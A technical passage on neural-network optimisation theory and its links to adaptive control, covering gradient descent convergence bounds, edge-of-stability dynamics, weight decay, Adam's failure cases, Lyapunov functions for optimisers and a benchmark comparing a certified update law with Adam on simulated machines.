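To first order, a gradient descent step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss by $\eta\|\nabla f\|^2$. Curvature can reduce this decrease by at most $\tfrac12L\eta^2\|\nabla f\|^2$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. If $\eta<2/L$, the loss therefore falls at every step until the gradient is zero.

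The rest of the proof resembles the bound on the integral of $e^2$ for the scalar controller. The loss cannot fall below its minimum, so the squared slopes have a finite sum. If $L=100$, $\eta=0.01$ and the loss starts 2 above its minimum, the sum is at most 400, so after 40,000 steps at least one squared slope must be 0.01 or less. In general, the smallest squared slope after $K$ steps is at most a constant divided by $K$.

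The quadratic loss $f=50\theta^2$ shows that the limit $2/L$ is exact. Its curvature is 100, so the limit is 0.02, and each step multiplies the error by $1-100\eta$. With a step of 0.019 the factor is $-0.9$, so the error changes sign each time and shrinks to half a percent of its initial size in 50 steps. With a step of 0.021 the factor is $-1.1$, and the error grows to 117 times its initial size in 50 steps.

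The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a minimum, because a point with zero slope can be a saddle. The lecture notes cite a result that gradient descent with small steps and a random start almost never converges to a saddle with a downward-curving direction, but that result sets no limit on how long the escape takes. The theorem also does not guarantee that the weights converge or even stay bounded. On the loss $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is typical of classification, the slope goes to zero while the weight grows without bound.

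The proof also doesn't depend on what the trained model does. It would still hold if someone swapped the labels "stop sign" and "speed limit" throughout the training set.

### Noisy gradients

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, proved a corresponding theorem for SGD on losses that need not be convex. They assume that the slope estimated from each batch is correct on average and has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$. For a constant step $\eta<2/L$ and $N$ steps, their bound becomes

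$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla f(\theta_R)\|^2\le\frac{1}{2-L\eta}\left(\frac{2\,(f(\theta_1)-f^*)}{N\eta}+L\sigma^2\eta\right),$$

where $f^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $R$ is a step picked at random.

The first term vanishes as training continues, but the second does not. With $L=100$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the bound never falls below 1. Reducing the step size to 0.001 lowers this floor to about 0.05 but makes the first term shrink more slowly. The floor corresponds to an ultimately bounded error, with batch noise as the disturbance. If the designer picks the best step size for each $N$, cutting the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps, compared with ten times as many without noise.

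The guarantee applies to an average over runs and over the random choice of $R$, whereas practitioners usually keep the last weights. Ghadimi and Lan chose a random step because the true slope is unknown, so it is hard to tell which step gave the best weights. They also describe a more reliable procedure that makes several runs and compares the results.

Both theorems need a value of $L$, and a deep network generally has none that holds everywhere. For the product of two weights from the previous section, with the loss $\tfrac12(wv-2)^2$, every pair with $wv=2$ has zero loss. The sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss) at these solutions is $w^2+v^2$, which is 4 at $w=v=\sqrt2$ and about 100 at $w=10$ and $v=0.2$. It grows without limit along the solutions as either weight gets larger in magnitude.

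Theorists have responded by letting the permitted curvature grow with the slope. *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Stochastic $(L_0,L_1)$-Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) derives tight bounds under this kind of condition for a version of SGD that divides each step by the length of the gradient. This division prevents steep regions of the loss from causing large jumps in the weights.

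### The edge of stability

In practice, engineers train with learning rates well above the limit of $2$ divided by the sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* with full-batch training, where every step uses all the examples, so noise cannot explain the result.

Cohen and colleagues trained one network, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, to classify 5,000 small photographs. With $\eta=0.01$, the sharpness rose steadily until it reached $2/\eta=200$. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, just as on the quadratic, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. The loss started falling again, with many small rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. When they cut the learning rate in a similar run, the sharpness started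 rising again until it reached the new, higher threshold.

The rise in sharpness is called "progressive sharpening", and the hovering that follows is called the "edge of stability". A small enough learning rate avoids the edge but slows training. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at such a rate and 1,000 at a larger one. On a standard image network trained with infinitesimal steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,228, so the learning rate would have to stay below 0.0009 to satisfy the lemma throughout.

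The two-weight loss shows why gradient descent can cross the threshold and still converge. If $r=wv-2$ is the output error, a gradient step multiplies $w^2-v^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2r^2$. Oscillation therefore brings the two weights closer in size, which lowers the sharpness. If training starts at $w=10$ and $v=0.21$ with $\eta=0.021$, the sharpness is 100 and the threshold is 95, so the error grows by about 10% per step. After about forty steps, the error has grown from 0.1 to about 3.3 and the loss has risen about a thousandfold. By then the sharpness has dropped to the threshold. The oscillation dies out, and the weights settle on a solution with zero error and a sharpness of about 91.

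In this example, gradient descent escapes only once. In a real network, progressive sharpening pushes the sharpness back up, so the two effects balance near $2/\eta$. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function whose final sharpness lies just below $2/\eta$, and proved why this happens from a large region of starting points. No comparable proof covers ordinary deep networks, and nobody knows for certain why they sharpen.

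Batch noise and momentum (adding a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one) affect the curvature that training reaches. Cohen and colleagues found that ordinary sharpness doesn't settle at any fixed value under SGD. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. With momentum, this settles near $2(1-\beta)/\eta$ for small batches and $2(1+\beta)/\eta$ for large ones. For $\beta=0.9$ and $\eta=0.01$ these values are 20 and 380, so the same $\beta$ and $\eta$ can lead to regions of the loss with very different curvature depending on the batch size.

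### What weight decay does at the edge

Weight decay multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\gamma$ at every step, where $\gamma$ is now the decay strength. This adds $\gamma$ to every curvature, so the threshold in the quadratic calculation falls to $2/\eta-\gamma$. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and a similar one for Adam, the most common optimiser for large networks.

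Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found that the formula can poorly predict where the sharpness settles. They trained a small fully connected network with $\eta=0.02$ and $\gamma=0.02$, for which the formula gives 99.98, but the sharpness settled near 80. The loss kept rising on some steps and falling on others while trending downward. By the usual reading, the run was safely away from the edge, because on a quadratic with that curvature any oscillation would shrink by 40% per step. Repeating the run from six random starts gave the same pattern.

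In convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, the sharpness still reached $2/\eta$, and weight decay made its oscillations die down faster. In both kinds of network, weight decay slowed progressive sharpening and delayed arrival at the edge of stability.

Saether and colleagues attribute the lower level to weight decay's pull toward the origin. If sharpness falls as the weights shrink, as it does in the two-weight example, decay counteracts progressive sharpening and can outweigh it. They measured both effects and found that decay was stronger in the fully connected network but not in the convolutional one. Their account is convincing about where the sharpness stops but less so about the oscillation, because their simplified model has no steady oscillation once decay is the stronger effect. The experiments also used only small networks and full batches. Even so, one counterexample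 is enough to show that sharpness below the threshold does not guarantee a stable training run.

### Adam's failure on a simple problem

Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. In 2018 Reddi, Kale and Kumar published a problem on which this method fails, with a single weight $x$ restricted to between $-1$ and 1. The losses repeat in the order $3x$, $-x$, $-x$. Their slopes add up to 1 per cycle, so the best fixed weight is $-1$, and gradient descent moves toward it.

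Suppose Adam uses no momentum and keeps only a tenth of its running average of squared gradients at each step. Once the average settles into a repeating three-step cycle, the steps are $-1.05$, $+0.76$ and $+0.97$ times the learning rate. The large gradient also increases the number it is divided by, so its step is hardly longer than the others. The weight therefore rises by 0.68 times the learning rate per cycle and ends at 1, the worst possible value.

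With Adam's usual memory of 0.999, the divisor barely changes within a cycle, and the weight moves in the right direction. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings in the normal range, there is some sequence of convex losses on which Adam fails. Their proposed fix never lets the divisor shrink. Most practitioners kept using the original Adam because real training data rarely resemble the counterexample. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) addresses oscillation that provably occurs in Adam.

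### Keeping large training runs stable

The main practical worry in a large run is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss that may or may not recover. Practitioners routinely add several safeguards against spikes to the optimiser. Nagwekar (2025) observes in *Towards Guided Descent* that the optimisation algorithms often look more like recipes than principled mathematics.

The simplest way to keep training stable is gradient clipping, which scales any gradient longer than a chosen limit $c$ down to length $c$. Under plain SGD, no single batch can then move the weights by more than $\eta c$. The weights can still drift over many steps, however, and clipping biases the gradient. In the three-loss problem, a limit of 1 turns the slopes into 1, $-1$ and $-1$, so gradient descent also ends at the wrong weight.

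Warm-up starts training at a tiny learning rate and raises it gradually. A freshly initialised network can already be sharp. One of Saether and colleagues' convolutional networks started with a sharpness of about 90, close to the stability threshold of 100 for a learning rate of 0.02. Kalra and colleagues found that sharpness in transformers trained with Adam and weight decay fell during warm-up, stayed near the stability threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose again when the rate came down.

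Measuring the sharpness of a large model directly takes too much computation, but it can be estimated from the smallest learning rate at which the next step would increase the loss. Finding that rate takes five or six evaluations of the loss. On saved copies of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, the estimated sharpness fell early in training and then kept rising through 4 trillion tokens of text. Progressive sharpening therefore occurs at a realistic scale. The OLMo-2 measurements are weaker evidence for the edge of stability, because the learning rate fell throughout training, which raised the threshold.

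Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size. If a layer's output goes straight into one of them, doubling the layer's weights $w$ changes nothing, so the loss depends only on their direction. The step that matters is then roughly $\eta/\|w\|^2$. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, derive an exact rule for this effective step $\Phi$ under SGD. If the decay strength $\lambda$ is constant and a prime marks the value at the next step, the rule is

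$$\Phi'=\Phi\cdot\frac{B}{1+G^2\Phi^2},\qquad B=\frac{\eta'}{\eta\,(1-\eta\lambda)(1-\eta'\lambda)}.$$

Here $G$ is the length of the gradient at weights of length 1. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so every gradient step lengthens the weights and shrinks $\Phi$. Weight decay shortens the weights, which enlarges $\Phi$.

When training has nearly converged, $G$ is close to zero and only the decay still changes the weights. At a constant rate with $\eta\lambda=0.001$, the effective step doubles about every 350 steps. In a regression problem that Amin and colleagues solve exactly, $\Phi$ takes about 1,500 steps to grow from 0.1 to 2, where the weights become unstable. The error then grows, the gradients lengthen the weights, and the cycle can start again. They prove that the point where decay balances this lengthening is unstable, so training with a constant rate and decay cannot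 settle there. Much the same mechanism caused bursts in adaptive control in the 1980s, when a leak slowly undid what the controller had learned.

Lowering the learning rate by 0.2% per step would cancel the growth in this example, because $B$ would then be about 1. Amin and colleagues also controlled $B$ directly while training ordinary networks and got the best accuracy when it was close to 1. This suggests one reason practitioners lower the learning rate during training.

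Large models can now be trained without spikes. Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, describes a mid-sized trial in which attention scores exceeded 1,000. The team added a rule that scales down the responsible weights whenever a score passes 100, and the full model then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. There was no full-sized run without the rule for comparison, so the result shows that the whole recipe worked but is weaker evidence that the rule itself prevented spikes.

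### The same devices in two fields

Several of these practices closely resemble fixes used in adaptive control. The table below follows the pairings Gaudio and colleagues made in 2019.

| Adaptive control | Machine learning | Where the likeness stops |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma-modification | L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights | The formula is the same under gradient descent, but the leak protects a running loop from disturbances and the penalty discourages overfitting |
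| Dead zone | Early stopping | A dead zone pauses learning while the error is below a known noise level and resumes afterwards; early stopping ends training when the loss on separate validation data rises |
| Projection operator | Projected gradient descent | The control version slows outward motion near the edge; the other takes a full step and then jumps to the nearest allowed point |
| Gains that depend on the input | Adaptive step sizes, as in Adam | One divides by the size of the input, the other by the size of past gradients |

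In regression, the gradient is the input times the error, so an update normalised by the input shrinks as the error does. Adam instead divides by a quantity that shrinks along with the gradient. If every gradient became a thousand times smaller, Adam's steps would soon return to their original size. It can therefore keep taking full-size steps near a solution unless someone lowers the learning rate. In control, Gaudio and colleagues note that nobody had proved the input-dependent gain law stable when the error passes through a plant's dynamics.

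Sigma-modification and L2 regularisation also differ under Adam. When the L2 penalty is added to the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient along with the rest, which weakens the decay of weights with large gradients. AdamW, now the standard version for large models, applies the decay directly to the weights instead.

E-modification, in which the leak is proportional to the error, has no established machine-learning counterpart in the literature covered here. Gaudio and colleagues list it beside sigma-modification but pair only sigma-modification with a machine-learning method. With two or more weights, the term $|e|\theta$ is generally not the gradient of any function, so no penalty on the loss can reproduce it. One could still scale weight decay by the current training loss, which would be easy to test.

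The comparison has also produced new results. For regression with squared error, the standard analysis of projected gradient descent gives a bound on total regret that grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. Gaudio and colleagues point out that a Lyapunov argument gives a constant bound if some fixed weights fit the data exactly. They also describe a control law that resembles momentum but makes the weights respond faster when the inputs are larger. This law remains stable when the inputs change over time, which the usual accelerated methods do not guarantee.

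### Lyapunov functions for existing optimisers

Adaptive control starts from $V$ and derives the rule. Optimisation theorists often work the other way round, with a popular rule already in hand and $V$ still to be found. Gradient descent with momentum is a simple case. In continuous time it reads

$$\dot\theta=-m,\qquad \dot m=\beta\,(\nabla f(\theta)-m),$$

where $\beta$ now sets how quickly the momentum $m$ follows the gradient. The loss alone won't do as a Lyapunov function, because momentum can carry the weights uphill. Adding a kind of kinetic energy solves the problem:

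$$V=\beta f(\theta)+\tfrac12\|m\|^2,\qquad \dot V=-\beta\,\nabla f^\top m+\beta\,m^\top\nabla f-\beta\|m\|^2=-\beta\|m\|^2 .$$

The cross terms cancel as they did for the scalar controller, but here the theorist makes them cancel by adjusting $V$ rather than the learning rule.

Lion is a more striking case because it came from a computer search over possible programs, at Google in 2023, rather than from a principle. It moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of a running average of gradients. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report a later analysis which found that Lion with weight decay $\lambda$ in effect minimises the loss subject to every weight staying between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$.

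The limit itself is easy to check. A step changes a weight by at most $\eta$ plus the decay, so

$$|\theta_{t+1}|\le(1-\eta\lambda)|\theta_t|+\eta ,$$

and a weight that starts within $1/\lambda$ stays there. With $\lambda=0.1$ the limit is 10. This proof does not depend on the loss or the data. The projection operator gives the same kind of guarantee, but Lion's users get theirs as a side effect of a rule chosen for performance.

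Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts each update so that it stretches all directions about equally. Its limit applies to the spectral norm, the most the weight matrix can stretch any input, and is again $1/\lambda$ when the adjustment is exact. In practice, Muon approximates the adjustment with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) cites a 2026 convergence proof by Kim and Oh that covers this approximation. Engineers had already scaled Muon to large language models by then.

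Ordinary weight decay shifts the solution, as sigma-modification does. On the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$, gradient descent with a decay of 0.1 settles at 1.82 instead of 2. Chen and colleagues went on to develop a "cautious" version, which applies decay to a weight only when the optimiser's own step moves that weight toward zero. When the weight in this example is between 0 and 2, the optimiser's step increases it, so the decay switches off and the weight reaches 2.

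Lyapunov functions for SGD, momentum, Lion, Muon and Adam with this form of weight decay show that training approaches points where the original loss has zero slope. In experiments on language models with 338 million to 2 billion weights, the change generally lowered the final loss under AdamW, Lion and Muon. AdamW with ordinary decay is the default method for large models, but the paper states that its convergence cannot be established because no Lyapunov function is available. Some less common methods do have a convergence proof of this kind.

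Most of these Lyapunov functions apply to the continuous-time version of each rule, in which the steps are infinitely small and the threshold $2/\eta$ is infinitely high. Real training takes finite steps, often at the edge of stability, where the loss rises on some steps. Chen and colleagues prove a convergence rate for Adam with cautious decay in discrete steps, but only under extra assumptions, including a smooth loss. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026) shows that the family of methods behind Muon also operates at the edge of stability.

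A few proofs now address large steps. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026), for instance, uses a Lyapunov argument that allows for randomness. These results concern only the training loss. An optimiser's Lyapunov function contains no term for the state of the machine that the trained network controls, so even a complete proof would not show whether that machine stays stable.

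## Running certified laws and Adam on the same data

Update laws from adaptive control also run differently in code than in their proofs. The proofs treat the weights as changing continuously, but a digital controller takes measurements and updates the weights at intervals. *From Adam to Adam-Like Lagrangians* (2026) notes that discretizing a continuous-time gradient method does not in general preserve its Lyapunov function or its stability guarantee.

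### From a continuous proof to discrete steps

The scalar controller shows what goes wrong. Suppose that the plant and the weight both advance in steps of length $h$. In one step, the Lyapunov function from the continuous proof changes by

$$\Delta V=-hke^2+\frac{h^2}{2}\left[(ke+\tilde\theta x)^2+\gamma x^2e^2\right].$$

The first term is the continuous result multiplied by $h$. The second is never negative, and it does not vanish when the tracking error is zero. With $x=1$, $e=0$ and a weight error of $-2$, a step of 0.01 seconds raises $V$ from 0.4 to 0.4002. The loop will probably behave well if the steps are short enough, but $V$ rises at some states however short they are, so the original proof fails.

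Fisher and Annaswamy (2022), in *Discrete-Time Adaptive Control of a Class of Nonlinear Systems Using High-Order Tuners*, avoid the problem by using a different error signal. If $t$ now counts the steps, the tracking error of the scalar controller obeys $e_{t+1}=(1-hk)e_t-h\tilde\theta_tx_t$. The controller knows everything in this equation except the weight error, so after measuring $e_{t+1}$ it can compute

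$$\epsilon_t=\frac{(1-hk)e_t-e_{t+1}}{h}=\tilde\theta_tx_t .$$

This links the weight error directly to a measurement, as in regression. With several weights and a list of inputs $\phi_t$, the signal is $\epsilon_t=\tilde\theta_t^\top\phi_t$, and the normalised update is

$$\hat\theta_{t+1}=\hat\theta_t-\gamma\frac{\phi_t\epsilon_t}{N_t},\qquad N_t=\max(\mu,\|\phi_t\|^2),$$

where $\mu$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Expanding the squared weight error gives

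$$\|\tilde\theta_{t+1}\|^2-\|\tilde\theta_t\|^2=-\frac{2\gamma\epsilon_t^2}{N_t}+\frac{\gamma^2\|\phi_t\|^2\epsilon_t^2}{N_t^2}\le-\gamma(2-\gamma)\frac{\epsilon_t^2}{N_t}.$$

The positive term is the overshoot, which has no counterpart in continuous time. Because $N_t$ is at least $\|\phi_t\|^2$, the weight error cannot grow for any gain between 0 and 2, whatever the inputs are. Without the division by $N_t$, the largest safe gain would depend on the largest input, which nobody knows in advance in a control loop.

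The regression example with true weights 3 and 1 and input $(1,1)$ shows the limit on $\gamma$. Starting from zero, the squared weight error is 10. One step with $\gamma=1$ reduces it to 2, and one with $\gamma=1.9$ reduces it only to 8.48. With $\gamma=2.1$ it rises to 11.68.

Landau and colleagues' textbook *Adaptive Control: Algorithms, Analysis and Applications* describes another solution, which is to use the error that remains after the update. The controller can compute this error before the update because it equals $\epsilon_t/(1+\gamma\|\phi_t\|^2)$. Using it makes the rule stable for any positive gain.

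A small $\epsilon_t$ relative to the input does not prove good tracking, since the input could be growing. Fisher and Annaswamy rule out this growth when the controller measures the plant's full state and the plant's nonlinear functions are known except for their coefficients. The tracking error then goes to zero without any excitation condition. They prove the same for a version with momentum, which performed about as well as the plain update in 2,000 simulated trials of an aircraft controller running at 100 steps per second.

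The stability proof for the certified laws assumes no disturbance. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) derives a bound in which a disturbance $d$ can raise the squared weight error by up to $2d^2/\|\phi\|^2$ in one step, which is large when the input $\phi$ is small. For example, if the weight is correct, the input is 0.01 and the disturbance is 0.03, a step with gain $\gamma=1$ and no lower limit $\mu$ on the divisor moves the weight by 3. Setting $\mu=1$ reduces the move to 0.0003. In a deep network, $\phi$ becomes the derivative of the output with respect to the weights, and the Taylor remainder acts as a further disturbance, so the weight error can grow even with a gain below 2.

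Sampling also degrades the signals that a law depends on. Patil estimated the unknown part of the plant's acceleration from velocity readings taken every millisecond. A higher estimator gain always reduces the error in the continuous-time formula, but the code held each reading constant until the next one, and a higher gain also amplified the error from holding. Beyond some point, raising the gain made the estimate worse. Extrapolating the velocity between readings removed most of this effect, but the largest error after settling was still 0.023 in one run, compared with 0.014 from the formula.

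### The cost of a gain matrix

The adaptation gain $\gamma$ can be a single number or a matrix $\Gamma$ that sets a different speed for each direction in weight space. In a least-squares law, the data determine the matrix:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Gamma^{-1}=\phi\phi^\top-\beta\Gamma^{-1}.$$

Each input lowers the gain in its own direction, and the forgetting rate $\beta$ raises it again. Directions that the data seldom cover therefore keep a high gain, so the weights learn faster when an informative input arrives. The discrete-time limit also applies to gain matrices. *Discrete-Time Adaptive State Tracking Control Schemes Using Gradient Algorithms* (2023) requires the largest eigenvalue of the gain matrix, scaled by a constant of the plant, to lie between 0 and 2.

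A matrix gain for a network with $p$ weights has $p^2$ entries. For 162 weights that is 26,244 numbers, which any computer can store. For a billion weights it is $10^{18}$ numbers, which take about four exabytes at four bytes each, whereas the weights take four gigabytes. A scalar gain adds one number and a diagonal gain adds one per weight, so either needs little more memory or computation than backpropagation alone. Adam's divisors amount to a diagonal gain. In *Analysis of Adam Algorithms for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Zheng, Jin and Guo (2026) suggest that the burden of matrix gains partly explains why gradient-type methods are so widely used.

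Stability proofs generally work with a scalar gain too. A full gain matrix speeds up learning but takes much more memory. The adaptive transformer that flew on a drone had about 40,000 weights and used a scalar gain of 0.02; a full matrix would have taken 6.4 gigabytes.

### Replaying stored data

Persistent excitation is an awkward requirement because the plant must keep making varied movements indefinitely. Concurrent learning, which Chowdhary and Johnson described in a 2011 paper, replaces it with memory. The controller stores informative measurements and includes them in every update:

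$$\dot{\hat\theta}=-\gamma\phi\epsilon-\gamma\sum_j\phi_j\epsilon_j .$$

For a model that is linear in its weights, the usual Lyapunov function then gives

$$\dot V=-(\tilde\theta^\top\phi)^2-\tilde\theta^\top\Big(\sum_j\phi_j\phi_j^\top\Big)\tilde\theta .$$

If the stored inputs cover every direction, the last term is negative for any nonzero weight error, and the weights converge even if the plant's later movements add no new information. In the regression example, the input $(1,1)$ alone left the weights at 2 and 2. Storing one earlier measurement, input $(1,0)$ with answer 3, would bring them to 3 and 1.

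A controller can check this condition by computing the smallest eigenvalue of the sum. The check is less conclusive in a deep network, because the derivatives at the stored points depend on the current weights and change as the network learns. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* explains that the smallest eigenvalue, the gains and the bounds on the remainder then together determine how fast the error decays, but only locally.

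*Concurrent Learning for System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks* (Hart, Patil and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all layers of a deep network. Its law also uses a full gain matrix, unlike the deep-network law described above, and doesn't need persistent excitation, unlike a least-squares law in *Lyapunov-based adaptive deep system identification for approximate dynamic programming* (Makumi, Patil and Dixon, 2025). On a simulated vehicle with six degrees of freedom, replay reduced the error in the learned dynamics by 41% along the path and by 66% at 100 random points away from it. Tracking was about the same with and without replay.

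The simulation did not really test long-term memory, because the stored data covered only the most recent second. A vehicle that made one informative manoeuvre and then flew straight would soon have lost the record of it.

The theorem also assumes that the loss is strictly convex over a ball centred on zero, which makes the best weights unique. In a tanh network like the one in the simulation, the sign reversals described earlier turn any useful solution into another, equally good one in the same ball. The assumption can therefore hold only if the weights around every hidden neuron are zero, and such a network ignores its input. A longer version of the work, *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (Hart, Patil and colleagues, 2025), defines a local form of uniqueness. Restricting the weights to a smaller set around one solution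 could repair the assumption, but the designer would have to know roughly where that solution is.

### A benchmark on four simulated machines

Patil published a direct comparison with Adam in September 2026. Its certified method, NODE-CL, stores short segments of recorded motion instead of single points. At each update it simulates the learned model from the start of every segment and compares the result with the plant's recorded motion. This avoids estimating acceleration, which no sensor measured. A Gauss-Newton gain matrix, which uses first derivatives to estimate the curvature of the loss, then rescales the update.

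The tests used four simulated machines from the DeepMind Control Suite: a pendulum, a pole on a cart, an acrobot (a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint) and a two-joint reaching arm. Each network had one hidden layer and between 73 and 162 weights, and learned from 60 seconds of data while a separate input kept the machine moving within limits. Patil repeated each test with five random seeds and used a sixth for tuning. The baseline ran Adam on the same data segments, chosen by the same rule.

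The table gives the learned model's median error in predicting one second ahead from new starting states, as a fraction of the normal variation in the state. The noisy runs added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.003 to the velocity readings.

| Machine | Untrained | NODE-CL, clean | Adam, clean | NODE-CL, noisy | Adam, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.16 | 0.035 | 0.183 | 0.038 | 0.141 |
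| Cart and pole | 2.08 | 0.381 | 0.311 | 0.302 | 0.741 |
| Acrobot | 1.52 | 1.545 | 1.002 | 1.279 | 2.129 |
| Reaching arm | 1.71 | 0.069 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.088 |

NODE-CL's clearest advantage over Adam was on the pendulum with clean data, where its worst seed had a lower error than Adam's best. With noise, NODE-CL's median error was still lower than Adam's, but Adam had the lowest error of all the methods tested on three of the five seeds. At a noise level of 0.01, Adam also had the lower median, at 0.18 against 0.23.

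On the cart and pole, Adam was slightly better than NODE-CL with clean data, though their ranges overlapped heavily. NODE-CL was much better with noise. Its median error was lower with noise than without, which suggests how much five-seed medians can vary by chance. The difference on the reaching arm was too small to mean much.

Neither method learned the acrobot well. With clean data, NODE-CL ended no better than the untrained network, while Adam reduced the error by a third. With noise, NODE-CL improved a little and Adam made the predictions worse than before training.

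Overall, NODE-CL handled this level of noise better than Adam, but the comparison cannot show that the guarantee was the reason. NODE-CL had a full gain matrix and Adam had a diagonal one, so better scaling of the updates could explain the whole difference. Tuning may also have mattered. Patil chose Adam's learning rate on a simulated two-link arm, not the cart and pole, and the best of the four values tried was the largest, so an even larger one might have worked better. The forgetting rate in NODE-CL's gain came from a tuning run on the cart and pole.

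At this size, the matrix added only about 10% to the computing time of an update. Replay added more. On the acrobot, updating the weights and choosing segments took NODE-CL about 1.4 seconds of processor time per second of simulated motion, and Adam about 1.3 seconds. Neither would have kept up with a real machine on that processor, although faster code might.

### Whether the benchmark runs were certified

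The theorem for NODE-CL requires its leak $k_\sigma$ to outweigh the Taylor remainder. Among other terms, the leak must exceed

$$\alpha\,T_s^3\,\bar v\,c\,\bar\theta_e ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning gain, $T_s$ is the length of a segment, and $\bar\theta_e$ is the largest weight error that the projection allows. The constants $\bar v$ and $c$ limit the first and second derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. Both are at least 1 here. The derivative with respect to an output bias is exactly 1, and so is one of the second derivatives when all the weights are zero.

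The benchmark used $\alpha=2$, $T_s=0.05$ and $\bar\theta_e=123$, so certification required a leak above 0.03. The leak was $10^{-9}$, about thirty million times too small, so none of the benchmark runs was certified. Patil describes the conditions as sufficient but not necessary.

Even if the leak condition had been met, the theorem would not have given a useful bound without excitation. With the benchmark's gain limits of $10^{-5}$ and $10^6$, the theorem's upper bound on the final weight error is more than 26 million, while the projection alone guarantees an error of at most 123.

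### The same gradient under two rules

Another of Patil's experiments separates the update rule from the gain matrix. The adjoint-window law simulates the model over a sliding window of recent data and computes the gradient of the prediction error by working backward through the simulation. It uses a constant gain, a leak and a projection. Online Adam uses the same kind of gradient without the leak or the projection.

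Patil tested certified laws and Adam on two small systems, for 120 seconds with three seeds. The systems were a plant that was itself a network with 25 known weights, and the two-link arm, modelled by a network with 86 weights.

| Measure | Adjoint-window law | Online Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the learned dynamics, 25 weights | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Error in the learned dynamics, 86 weights | 0.089 | 0.12 |
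| Final weight error relative to the start, 25 weights | 0.85 | 1.31 |
| Time per update, 25 and 86 weights | 1.4 and 2.5 ms | 1.4 and 2.5 ms |

Each rule was more accurate on one of the two systems, and the ranges across seeds overlapped on both. With only three seeds, the results suggest that the law designed from a proof performed about as well as Adam for the same amount of computation, which is encouraging for using such laws on small models. But these runs did not meet the proof's conditions either. To meet them with the leak used on the 25-weight network, the window would have had to be about 0.01 seconds or less, the interval between two stored samples.

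The only large difference is in the weight error. Under Adam, the weights moved away from their true values even though the network learned the dynamics well. This is possible because the data covered only some directions in weight space. Adam's scaling enlarges small gradients, so it may have moved the weights substantially in directions that hardly affected the predictions. A larger weight error can matter later if the plant moves into a region where those directions affect the output.

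The projection probably does not explain the difference. The initial weight error was 40% of the size of the true weights, so Adam's final error was about 52%. Weights that close to the true ones lie well inside the allowed set, whose radius was twice the size of the true weights. An engineer could also add the same projection to Adam with almost no extra computation, which would guarantee that the weights stay bounded.

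Replay made a bigger difference than the choice between these two rules. A simpler concurrent-learning law, which uses stored points and a constant gain, reached errors of 0.0069 and 0.023, about a quarter of the adjoint-window law's errors. However, it needed acceleration estimates, which the window methods avoid, and laws of this type were generally less accurate than NODE-CL in the benchmark.

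### A Lyapunov function for Adam

Adam can have a guarantee of its own. Zheng and colleagues add a projection and analyse it on streams of data in which the true weights may drift. If $s_i$ is Adam's divisor for weight $i$, $m_i$ its momentum and $\beta_1$ the fraction of momentum kept at each step, their Lyapunov function is

$$V=\sum_i\left(s_i\tilde\theta_i^2+\beta_1^2\frac{m_i^2}{s_i}\right).$$

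With sufficiently exciting data they prove a bound on the weight error, and without excitation they still prove one on the average prediction error. When $\beta_1$ is close to zero and Adam's memory of squared gradients is long, the bound on the squared weight error is of the order

$$\alpha^2+\alpha C_w^2+\frac{C_\Delta}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is now the step size, $C_w$ measures the noise and $C_\Delta$ the drift. Long steps amplify the noise, and short ones cannot keep up with the drift.

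Practitioners usually set $\beta_1=0.9$. The prediction theorem allows this, but the explicit settings for the weight theorem require $\beta_1^2$ to be below a sixth of the step size. For a step size of 0.01, $\beta_1$ must be about 0.04 or less, which is almost no momentum.

The theorems' assumptions also rule out many networks. In the two-weight network from the discussion of deep networks, every derivative is zero when both weights are zero, even though the output is wrong. If the allowed set includes that point, the excitation condition and the condition for the prediction bound both fail. The theorems apply more naturally to models such as logistic regression. They assume bounded inputs, so they do not prove that a control loop is stable.

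### What the proof costs in accuracy

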